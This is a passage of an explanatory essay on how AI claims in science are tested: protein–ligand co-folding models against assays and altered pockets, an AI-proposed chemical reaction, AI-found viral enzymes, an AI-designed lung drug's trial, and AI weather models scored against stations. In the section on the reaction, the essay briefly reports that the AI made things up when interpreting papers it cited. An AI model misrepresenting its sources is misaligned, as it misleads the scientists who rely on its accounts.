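where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the i-th of its n atoms. By convention, a prediction is correct if the RMSD is below 2 Å, which is slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. On a standard test called PoseBusters, AlphaFold 3 was correct about 81% of the time, against 38% for the best earlier method, according to Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. When users also specify the pocket, AlphaFold 3 reaches 93%, and a conventional docking program reaches about 60%. Docking programs try many positions for the ligand, usually in a protein of fixed shape, and score each position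 with rough formulas for the physical forces.

### A crystal structure and a binding assay

Crystallographers measure a structure by growing a crystal of the protein with the ligand inside and recording how it scatters X-rays. To map the electrons in the crystal, they need the strength of each scattered beam and its phase (where its crests fall), but detectors record only the strength. They often take their first phases from a similar structure, which may now itself be a prediction. They then build atoms into the map and refine the positions, much as the A-Lab's critics did with powders. The ligand tends to be the least certain part, because it may move about or be missing from some copies of the protein. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues note in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) that many entries in the Protein Data Bank fail even relaxed quality standards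 for this kind of test.

A binding assay needs much less theory. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, used one on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Mac1 has a pocket that binds a chemical tag called ADP-ribose on other proteins, and a drug could prevent this by occupying the pocket.

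In an assay of this type, a researcher pipettes equal amounts of Mac1 into a row of small wells, along with a short protein fragment that carries the tag. Mac1 has one dye attached to it and the fragment has another. The researcher then adds the candidate ligand at eight different concentrations and waits. An instrument flashes light that excites the first dye. Wherever a fragment sits in Mac1's pocket, the dyes are close enough for energy to pass to the second dye, which glows in its own colour. Ligands that enter the pocket push fragments out, so that colour fades. In the simplest case, the fraction of the signal that remains at a ligand concentration c is

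f = 1 / (1 + c/IC₅₀),

where IC₅₀ is the concentration that halves the signal. If 40% of the signal remains at 60 µM (millionths of a mole per litre), then

IC₅₀ = 60 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 40 µM.

In practice the researcher fits the curve to all eight wells, which also shows whether the signal falls in the expected way.

A ligand that absorbs the light, or damages Mac1, would also weaken the signal. The researcher can detect the absorption by adding the ligand to a pair of permanently joined dyes. Combining results from different laboratories is harder, because an IC₅₀ depends on conditions such as the amount of fragment in the well. According to slides on Boltz-2 from IEEE, its developers put 90% of the weight on differences between compounds when training the model to predict binding strength, to reduce this noise.

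The assay gives one number, from which we can infer almost nothing about the ligand's position. The ligand could even be sitting elsewhere on Mac1 and distorting the pocket. Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that many experiments can show whether a molecule binds, but very few apart from X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy of frozen samples can definitively show where.

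### Success falls on less familiar complexes

Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model called Protenix on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff in September 2021. For each one, they looked for the most similar complex in the training data. They calculated similarity by multiplying the percentage of the pocket that the two complexes shared by a score between 0 and 1 for how well the ligands overlapped in shape and chemical features. For example, a pocket match of 80% and an overlap of 0.5 give a similarity of 40.

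All four models did worse as similarity fell, and Walters describes the decline as almost linear. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on only 23.3% of the complexes with a similarity of 20 or less, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder by giving a docking program the measured shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the physics of the unfamiliar ones was not unusually difficult. They also tried copying the most similar training complex, placing the new ligand in the old one's position and removing any collisions between atoms. Judged by RMSD, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3 on the familiar complexes. Copying isn't a practical method, because finding the most similar complex required knowing the answer, but it shows that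 a high score on familiar complexes is possible with hardly any physics.

This makes the headline score of 81% less impressive, since 87% of the PoseBusters complexes have a similarity above 50. More data of the same kind did not obviously help. Boltz-2 was trained on data up to June 2023, but it handled unfamiliar complexes no better than Boltz-1 did.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that its newer, proprietary model, IsoDDE, had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes, to 50% according to Clinical Laboratory International. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called it a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The company has not published the method or the full training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra data.

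### Hundreds of new ligands for one protein

The results of the Mac1 study were more favourable. Kim and colleagues had not published their measured structures of Mac1 with 551 ligands, so these were held-back measurements. The ligand was clear enough to score in 489 of the structures. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and the docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%.

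The models did badly at predicting how ligands changed the protein's shape. In 19 of the measured structures, part of Mac1's chain had flipped over, and in 20 others a loop had swung about 8 Å outwards. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of the 19 flips and none of the 20 open loops, and it predicted 8 flips that had not happened. It still placed these ligands well. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned which contacts ligands usually make, rather than the physics that produces them.

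They also tested whether the models could rank ligands by strength, using 202 that had a full set of assay results. Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the measurements, well above AlphaFold 3's confidence score (0.31) and the docking score (0.23). But Boltz-2's IC₅₀ values were typically wrong by a factor of about 15, mostly because it overestimated binding strength. A straight-line correction reduced this to a factor of about 3.5, compared with 4.8 from guessing the average strength every time. The correction was fitted to the same measurements, so the error would probably be larger on new ligands.

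Every Mac1 ligand in the set binds, but a drug designer also has to recognise molecules that don't. Kim and colleagues therefore used three earlier searches in which laboratories had tested hundreds of molecules that docking programs had suggested. The table gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, which would be 50% for guesswork.

| Target protein | Molecules tested (binders) | Docking | Boltz-2 strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
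|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 (201) | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 (205) | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 (247) | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were close to useless for this purpose, and Boltz-2 was about as good as docking, which is roughly 10,000 times faster. The comparison may favour docking, since most of the molecules had been chosen by docking.

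Even a simple baseline can be hard to beat at ranking compounds by binding strength. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) looked at 643 compounds that a laboratory had assayed against one little-studied protein. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight gave a correlation of 0.47 with the measured order, because heavier molecules tend to bind more strongly. Boltz-2's ranking gave 0.40. This is only one protein, but it suggests that any method said to predict binding strength should have to rank compounds better than molecular weight does.

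### Pockets that should no longer work

Masters and colleagues kept to known proteins and altered them. They started with CDK2, a human enzyme, and ATP, a molecule that supplies energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids have side chains within 3.5 Å of the ATP. In the sequence they gave to the models, the researchers replaced all eleven in three different ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP in place;
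- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket;
- with amino acids as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom all placed ATP correctly in the normal protein and left it there after the change to glycine. With phenylalanine in the pocket, two of the models still kept the ATP entirely inside, and the other two moved it only partly out. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The results were similar for MEK1, an enzyme whose structure with the chosen drug was not in the training data. The exception was RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which never placed the drug correctly. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. For each type of alteration, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

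Part of the reason is probably that most of these models also look up related proteins and use their sequences as input, and changing eleven amino acids out of about 300 hardly affects which relatives turn up. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the ligand in its original position. This is a problem even if the models only predict where a ligand would sit if it did bind, because the changes should then have lowered their confidence.

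Nobody made these altered proteins or measured whether they bind ATP. Masters and colleagues relied on physical reasoning and on simulations of the moving atoms, which gave these probabilities of finding the ligand in the pocket:

| System | Probability of being bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, normal pocket | 0.61 |
| Glycine pocket | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine pocket | 0.00 |
| Pocket of dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |

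The glycine result is weak evidence against the models because the simulation implies that ATP still binds about half as strongly as before. The odds of being bound fell from 0.61/0.39 ≈ 1.56 to 0.42/0.58 ≈ 0.72. The other two pockets provide much stronger evidence.

In another test, Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups (small groups of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) to a glucose molecule, which should weaken its hold on its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they described as the expected response. In their own simulation, however, the glucose had an 81% chance of still being bound at that point, and a 6% chance after the second group. AlphaFold 3 barely moved the glucose after the first group, so its prediction was arguably closer to the truth. Simulations also depend on approximate formulas for the forces between atoms,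 so an assay should settle the disagreement.

### How both sets of results can be true

| Study | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | About 70% of new Mac1 ligands placed correctly by the two best models | None of 20 open loops predicted, and weak separation of binders from non-binders by AlphaFold 3 |
| Škrinjar and colleagues | High success on complexes that resemble the training data | Much lower success on complexes that do not |
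| Masters and colleagues | ATP placed correctly in normal CDK2 by all four models | ATP often left in pockets that should repel it |

Although the Mac1 ligands were new, the pocket was already known, since up to 326 of the same team's Mac1 structures were public before the models' training data ended. A model that reuses ligand positions common in similar pockets should do well on Mac1, because real ligands tend to bind there in similar ways. It would also put ATP into a ruined CDK2 pocket, because the rest of the sequence still looks like CDK2. Reusing common positions would also explain how AlphaFold 3 could place a ligand correctly in a protein whose shape it had got wrong.

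Kim and colleagues saw no meaningful link between AlphaFold 3's accuracy and a ligand's similarity to the Mac1 ligands in its training data, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues found a strong link with similarity. But Kim and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the ligands' chemical diagrams, and Škrinjar and colleagues compared how the ligands sit in their pockets. Two molecules with very different diagrams can fill the same space and touch the same amino acids. The pocket was also the same for every Mac1 ligand, so the half of Škrinjar and colleagues' measure that compares pockets would hardly have varied.

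The models may still have learned some physics. Hasyim sampled Boltz-2's possible outputs, including rare ones, and found realistic shape changes along with a bias towards crystal structures near the training data. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), a review, describes a case in which Boltz-2's training data contained an error that its predictions did not repeat. The review also reports that another group found Boltz-2 insensitive to changes in the binding site's amino acids.

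### Altering a protein and repeating the assay

Testing a model on another structure that resembles its training data reveals little about whether it copies or has learned how atoms interact, because either kind of model would probably get it right. Suppose a copying model is right 80% of the time on familiar complexes and a model that has learned the interactions is right 90% of the time. Ten correct predictions in a row then favour learning over copying by a factor of only (0.9/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 3.2. Now suppose the protein is altered so that the ligand no longer binds, and the copying model predicts this 10% of the time while the model that has learned the interactions predicts it 80% of the time. A single correct prediction then favours learning by a factor of 8.

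A mutation can also change drug binding enough for a rough assay to detect. The T790M mutation, which changes one amino acid in the protein EGFR, weakens the binding of the cancer drug lapatinib about 360-fold, according to *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark* (2025). If 0.01 µM of the drug were enough to bind half the normal protein, binding half the mutant would take about 3.6 µM. *CONFIDE* (2025) cites measurements on BTK, another drug target, in which one mutation left no detectable binding and another left only weak binding.

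Many errors cancel when the same person runs the same assay on the normal and altered proteins. If the stock of ligand is 20% weaker than its label says, for example, both IC₅₀ values will be wrong by the same proportion and their ratio will be right. Two other problems remain. The alteration may also change how tightly the dyed fragment binds, which affects the IC₅₀ through the relation

Kᵢ = IC₅₀ / (1 + L/K_d),

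where Kᵢ measures the ligand's own binding, L is the concentration of free fragment, and K_d is the concentration at which the fragment fills half the pockets. The researcher therefore has to measure K_d separately for each protein. The altered protein may also fail to fold, in which case nothing would bind and the test would say little about the pocket. This is a serious risk with eleven changes at once and usually a smaller one with a single change. Checking that the protein still melts at a similar temperature would help to rule it out.

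None of the three main studies altered a real protein to test the models. Škrinjar and colleagues used measured structures, Kim and colleagues used measured structures and assays, and Masters and colleagues altered proteins only on a computer.

Other studies have compared predictions with measurements on mutated proteins, with mixed results. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* tested Boltz-2 on drugs that block enzymes called kinases, including mutants that resist those drugs. Boltz-2 did well. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.81 with measured strengths, against 0.53 for a simple rule based on each drug's average strength, although it predicted strong binders as too weak and weak binders as too strong. Measurements on well-known resistant mutants have been public for years, so some may have been in its training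 data. Predictions of shape were worse. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with strong effects. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, AlphaFold 3's predictions barely changed even when researchers mutated regions that experiments had shown to control how a protein folds.

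A fairer test would use alterations that nobody has measured. This would work even for a proprietary system like IsoDDE, because its training data cannot contain assay results that don't exist yet. The developers would first commit to a predicted change in binding strength for each altered protein. A laboratory could then order the altered genes, have bacteria make the proteins, and run the assay on each one. The set should include some changes near the pocket that leave binding intact or strengthen it, because otherwise a model that always predicted weaker binding would pass.

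## Reactions, enzymes and drugs proposed by AI

A binding assay can show that a molecule sticks to a protein, but not that it will help a patient. Other AI proposals leave a similar gap between what people can test quickly and what they want to know. The gap was small for a chemical reaction that AI systems proposed in October 2026, because chemists mainly wanted to know whether it made the right product. It is larger for some virus enzymes that Anthropic announced in September 2026, because nobody has shown what they do. For the lung drug rentosertib, people can quickly measure how much air patients can breathe out, but they want to know how long patients live.

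### A new reaction in 31 days

Molecule.one, a Polish start-up with a robot chemistry laboratory, worked on the reaction with Google DeepMind. They connected Google's model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, the start-up's chemistry platform, and asked for a promising new research direction. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* credits the two AI systems with having "conceived and validated" the process in 31 days, although human chemists solved the main problem along the way.

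The AI proposed to join two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond, by removing a nitrogen atom, all in one container. A simple example shows the idea. Chemists can easily link benzylamine and benzaldehyde, two cheap chemicals that each contain a ring of six carbon atoms, to make dibenzylamine:

ring–CH₂–NH–CH₂–ring.

If they then remove the nitrogen and its hydrogen, and the loose ends join up, they get bibenzyl:

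ring–CH₂–CH₂–ring.

Chemists routinely use linking steps like the first one, and suppliers sell thousands of suitable starting compounds. A cheap, reliable way to remove the nitrogen afterwards would therefore let them make many new molecules.

On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds. Human chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started work two days later. The reactions made some promising intermediate products but did not remove the nitrogen. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, chemists then found that two ingredients in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible. Neither the people nor the AI had noticed this in advance.

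Almost all the experiments relied on the same false assumption, that the two ingredients could share a container, so hundreds of failures were hardly more informative than one. This is a practical case of Duhem's problem. Someone who only counted the failures could have concluded that the idea was hopeless. Luckily, one of the AI's experiments left out the bad combination, and it worked.

IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that the chemists ran some checks of their own before the next round with the AI. In that round, they and the AI replaced the problem ingredient and changed other conditions, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final set of seven one-pot reactions, six gave the intended result.

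### How a chemist identifies the product

To count a success, somebody has to establish what is in the container. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* lists liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry among the methods its laboratory uses. In liquid chromatography, a pump pushes the mixture through a packed tube, and different substances come out at different times. A mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge and measures their mass. In the example above, dibenzylamine has a mass of 197.120 units and bibenzyl 182.110. The difference is the mass of the lost nitrogen and hydrogen:

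14.003 + 1.008 = 15.011.

A peak at the lower mass is good evidence that the nitrogen has gone, but it doesn't show how the remaining atoms are connected. For example, 4-benzyltoluene has the same atoms as bibenzyl and therefore the same mass, but it has one CH₂ group between the rings and a CH₃ group on the far side of one of them.

Chemists can tell bibenzyl from 4-benzyltoluene by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). They put the sample in a strong magnet and record the radio frequencies that its hydrogen nuclei absorb. The frequency depends slightly on the neighbouring atoms, and the size of each signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it. Bibenzyl gives two groups of signals, from ten hydrogens on the rings and four between them. 4-benzyltoluene gives three groups, from nine, two and three hydrogens. A chemist who has pure bibenzyl can also run it through the same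 machines and compare the results.

The theory behind NMR is complex, but nobody in this case disputes it, and none of it came from Gemini or Maria. Bibenzyl is also easier to identify than the A-Lab's powders were. All the molecules of a pure compound have the same atoms joined in the same order, whereas two metals can share the positions in a crystal at random.

Other chemists can repeat the reaction by hand, which guards against faults in the robots. Molecule.one did this with an earlier reaction, which it developed with OpenAI and announced in June 2026. Its robots had run 10,080 reactions and found that an additive called TEMPO raised the yield of a common coupling reaction. When human chemists repeated the work at a larger scale, the yield rose for 11 of 14 pairs of starting compounds, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. If the additive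 did nothing, and each pair were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 11 or more increases would be

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 3%.

Identifying the product of the October reaction doesn't settle other claims about it. Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. That is weaker than being new to science, as the A-Lab's team found out. The explanation of how the nitrogen leaves could also be wrong, because the right product can form by an unexpected route. This is a realistic worry, since the AI made things up when interpreting some of the papers it cited. A chemist who only wants the product can ignore the explanation, but predicting which other starting compounds will work probably depends on it.

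It is also unknown whether any of the compounds would make a good drug. UChicago News' *UChicago chemists invent new way to swap nitrogen into molecules* explains that moving a single nitrogen atom can determine whether a drug binds to its protein, so removing one may ruin a molecule as easily as improve it.

### Enzymes found in virus DNA

Anthropic's biologists gave AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA, and told them to look for interesting new ones. The agents wrote their own software to search databases containing billions of gene sequences, according to Carl Zimmer of The New York Times. Scripps News reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and that Anthropic then narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling.

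One agent noticed repeating DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. The genes belonged to jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and the repeats appeared to encode RNA molecules. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell.

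The sequences alone are weak evidence for that. A gene that resembles those of known reverse transcriptases probably makes an enzyme of the same family, but an enzyme can lose its original activity as it evolves even if its sequence changes little. The RNA genes are even less certain, because they are hard to tell apart from random sequence.

The best additional evidence came from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers infected bacteria with jumbo phages and recorded all the viral RNA. In such experiments, a researcher breaks open the infected cells, extracts the RNA, copies it into DNA with a well-understood reverse transcriptase, and sequences millions of fragments. A computer then matches each fragment to its place in the virus's DNA and counts the fragments from each gene. Anthropic's AI found the 2022 data and reported high levels of RNA from the arrays.

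People made the measurements behind these counts four years before the claim, so the data don't depend on the AI. Anyone who suspects a mistake in the AI's analysis can download the data and count again. But high counts show only that the virus makes a lot of this RNA. Anthropic's scientists think the enzyme uses the RNA to function, though the counts could be just as high if the RNA did something unrelated, such as interfering with the bacterium's own genes.

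Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, says he had already found the same systems and shared his unpublished work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

Anthropic said that its biologists had analysed and tested the finding, but they have not determined what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results did not demonstrate gene editing. To get from the RNA counts to gene editing, biologists would need to test several claims separately:

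| Claim | A suitable test | What people read off |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme copies RNA into DNA | Mix the purified enzyme with RNA and the building blocks of DNA, then repeat with its active site disabled | Whether new DNA appears |
| It needs RNA from the array | Repeat without that RNA, or with a scrambled version | How much DNA appears |
| The system helps the virus | Delete it from the virus and infect bacteria | The number of clear spots where the virus has killed the bacteria |
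| People can use it to edit genes | Put it into cells along with a chosen target | The share of cells with the intended change |

An enzyme could pass the first two tests and still be useless for editing genes. The third test is easy to read because a student can count clear spots on a dish, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. Some viruses use reverse transcriptases against other viruses. If ARTs have the same function, deleting them might make no difference in a dish without a rival virus.

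### Rentosertib and the volume of a breath

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within roughly three to five years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the enzyme TNIK as a target and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of rentosertib.

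The trial enrolled 71 patients in China and lasted 12 weeks. Chance decided who received a placebo and who received one of three doses of rentosertib, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The primary endpoint, the result that the trial was mainly designed to measure, was the share of patients with at least one new or worsened medical problem during treatment:

| Group | Patients | With at least one problem |
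|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (70.6%) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72.2%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83.3%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83.3%) |

Serious problems that doctors attributed to the treatment were uncommon. Patients who stopped taking the drug mostly did so because of liver trouble or diarrhoea.

Attention went to a secondary result, forced vital capacity. To measure it, a patient breathes in as far as possible and blows all the air out into a machine that records the volume. Reading the volume takes very little theory, though the volume depends on how hard the patient tries. After 12 weeks, forced vital capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on 60 mg once a day and fallen by an average of 20.3 ml in those on the placebo.

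The difference of 118.7 ml would matter if it lasted, because untreated patients often lose around 200 ml a year. But the groups were tiny. The 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo, which extend about 87.5 and 95.9 ml on either side of the averages. Treating the two groups' errors as independent, the interval for the difference is roughly

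118.7 ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 119 ± 130 ml,

so it runs from about −11 to 249 ml and just includes no effect at all. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three doses, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it really is. The trial gives a decent reason to run a larger one, but not much confidence that the drug works. Insilico also started a similar early trial in the United States.

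The evidence on safety is limited for the same reason. Even if none of the 54 patients on rentosertib had a particular side effect, its true rate could be as high as about 3/54, or 5.6%, so the trial could easily have missed a side effect that kills one patient in fifty.

A drug that really improved breathing could still damage something else, so patients might not live longer or better. Doctors call forced vital capacity a surrogate marker here because it stands in for those outcomes, which are what patients ultimately care about. It is one of the better surrogates. Patients whose capacity falls quickly tend to die sooner, and regulators have approved other drugs for the disease largely based on this measure.

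### The heart drugs that worked on the marker

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic example of a marker that misled doctors. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. It seemed reasonable to infer that they would prevent some of the deaths, and doctors were already prescribing them when CAST began in the late 1980s.

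Patients in CAST first tried the drugs while a portable recorder counted their heartbeats. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main part of the trial, where chance decided whether they kept taking the drug or received a placebo. So the drugs had already passed the test of the marker in every patient who took part. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) gave the results for encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*:

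| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In the drug group, 8.3% of patients died, against 3.5% in the placebo group. If the drugs had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. The extra deaths probably occurred because the drugs slow the electrical signals in the heart, and in damaged muscle a slowed signal can circle round and set off a fatal rhythm.

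The recorders had counted the beats correctly. The mistake was in the theory that connected the beats to the deaths, and more accurate recorders would not have exposed it. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that a drug reduces the extra beats by an amount s, that each unit of reduction prevents b deaths per thousand patients, and that the drug causes h deaths per thousand in other ways. The number of deaths it prevents is then

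bs − h.

The recorder measures only s. Doctors had assumed that b was well above zero and h was small, and at least one of those assumptions was badly wrong. Counting deaths in both groups measures the whole expression, and nobody has to know b or h to do it.

That is the main reason counting deaths needs less theory. A cardiologist who believed in the drugs and one who distrusted them could agree on who had died. They might have disagreed about the first two rows of the table, because deciding whether an abnormal rhythm caused a sudden death takes medical judgement, but the totals of 63 and 26 don't depend on that judgement. The comparison still needs random assignment, so that the groups start out alike, and somebody has to keep track of every patient, but neither requires a theory of the heart. The totals show that the drugs killed people, but they don't show how.

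A surrogate marker can lead to the right conclusion about one drug and the wrong conclusion about another. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (1994), simvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol, the kind associated with heart disease, by about 35%. Over five years, 182 of 2,221 patients on the drug died, compared with 256 of 2,223 on a placebo. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested torcetrapib, which lowered LDL by about 25% and raised HDL, the supposedly protective kind, by 72%. All the patients took a standard cholesterol drug. Of the approximately 7,500 who also took torcetrapib, 93 died, compared with 59 in a control group of the same size.

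An AI system that chose drugs by their effect on cholesterol would have rated torcetrapib highly. Its model of how drugs change cholesterol could be perfectly accurate, and every blood test would support its predictions. But a blood test only measures what is in the blood, and repeating it would not expose a false belief about what follows from the result. The same applies to the RNA counts for Anthropic's enzymes and to measurements of the air that patients blow out in a trial of rentosertib.

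### What the better tests cost

Death counts are expensive because most patients in a trial survive it. The rentosertib trial was far too small to detect even a harm like the one in CAST. There, the drugs caused about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients in ten months. At that rate, 54 patients treated for 12 weeks would suffer on average

54 × 0.048 × (12 / 43) ≈ 0.7

extra deaths, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck.

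Much larger trials can also be inconclusive. Richeldi, du Bois and colleagues (2014) tested nintedanib, now a standard treatment for the same lung disease, in *Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. They treated more than 1,000 patients for a year. The drug roughly halved the loss of forced vital capacity, which was a clear result. Deaths fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, but a difference of that size could quite easily have been chance. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting such a difference would need about

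(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.078 × 0.922 + 0.055 × 0.945) / (0.078 − 0.055)² ≈ 1,800

patients in each group, or about 3,700 in all, followed for a year.

Proposed reactions can be checked much faster than proposed drugs. Molecule.one's laboratory was running 12,000 small reactions a week in October 2025, according to the company's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025). At that rate, the first 384 experiments with Gemini would take less than six hours of its capacity. More robots could shorten that time, but they can't shorten the year that doctors need to follow each patient. Faster AI proposals are therefore likely to add to the backlog of untested hypotheses. A company with hundreds of AI-designed drugs will have to use assays and surrogate markers to decide which few go into large trials. This is a sensible use of those measurements, because a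 drug that doesn't block its target, or that damages the liver in a small trial, can be dropped before thousands of people take it.

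## Weather stations against AI weather models

A weather forecast can be tested much sooner than a drug can. If a model predicts 34 °C in Nagpur on Thursday afternoon, somebody there can read a thermometer at that time. Nobody could have trained the model on that reading, so each day provides new held-back measurements. The instruments are mostly simple, such as barometers, rain gauges and thermometers, which makers took more than a century to bring into agreement.

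Few sciences have so many measurements that need little theory. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) drew on a public database with more than 14,000 active stations and a commercial service that covers over 150,000. But stations are scarce in many poor countries and scarcer still at sea, which is a problem for AI weather models because they need weather data for the whole globe. Most are neural networks that take in the state of the whole atmosphere and predict its state 6 to 24 hours later. The computer then feeds each prediction back in to get the next one.

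### How a reanalysis fills the gaps

Developers get a complete record of past weather from a reanalysis, which blends observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. The most widely used one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and gives values on a grid with cells about 30 km across. ECMWF's computers run a physics-based forecast a few hours ahead and then pull it towards what the instruments recorded, using more than ten million observations a day. For a single temperature, a simplified version of the calculation is

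T = T_m + K(T_s − T_m), with K = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_s²),

where T_m is the model's value, T_s is the station's reading, and σ_m and σ_s are their typical errors.

Suppose the model gives 31 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 34 °C. The thermometer may be accurate to a tenth of a degree, but it stands in one field, which could easily differ by 2 °C from the average over the whole cell. Then K = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the blended value is 31.6 °C. Where there are no observations, the value comes from the model alone. So a number in ERA5 depends on far more theory than a thermometer reading does.

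Researchers train nearly all AI weather models on ERA5 and usually score them against it too, so it is not an independent check on these models. If ERA5 is 1 °C too cool in a certain valley, an AI model that reproduces it perfectly will have the same error, but its measured error will be zero. A physics model that predicts the correct temperature there will appear to be wrong by 1 °C.

### Scoring forecasts at the station

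Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven leading AI models with readings from 458 Indian weather stations in 2022. The models' average errors in temperature and wind were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Most of the models agreed best with ERA5. The main exception was Aurora, which agreed best with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. Aurora's developers had trained it on sixteen datasets, including HRES forecasts.

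Some of the extra error would be there even if ERA5 were a perfect record of averages over grid cells, because a station measures only one spot. If a forecast is typically wrong by 1.5 °C for the cell, and the spot typically differs from the cell by 1.2 °C, independent errors combine to

√(1.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.9 °C,

which is 28% larger. So the 15 to 45% doesn't tell us how much scoring against ERA5 flatters the models. It does tell people in India roughly how much worse the forecasts are for a particular place than the usual scores suggest.

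Rain gauges are less trustworthy than thermometers. The AI models predicted slightly more rain over the monsoon than the gauges recorded, and Gupta and colleagues suspect the gauges undercounted, since wind and splashing can keep water out of them. The models also predicted too little heavy rain. Undercounting can't easily explain that, because it would make the shortfall look smaller than it is. Averaging over a grid cell may explain some of it, because averaging lowers the heaviest rainfall values.

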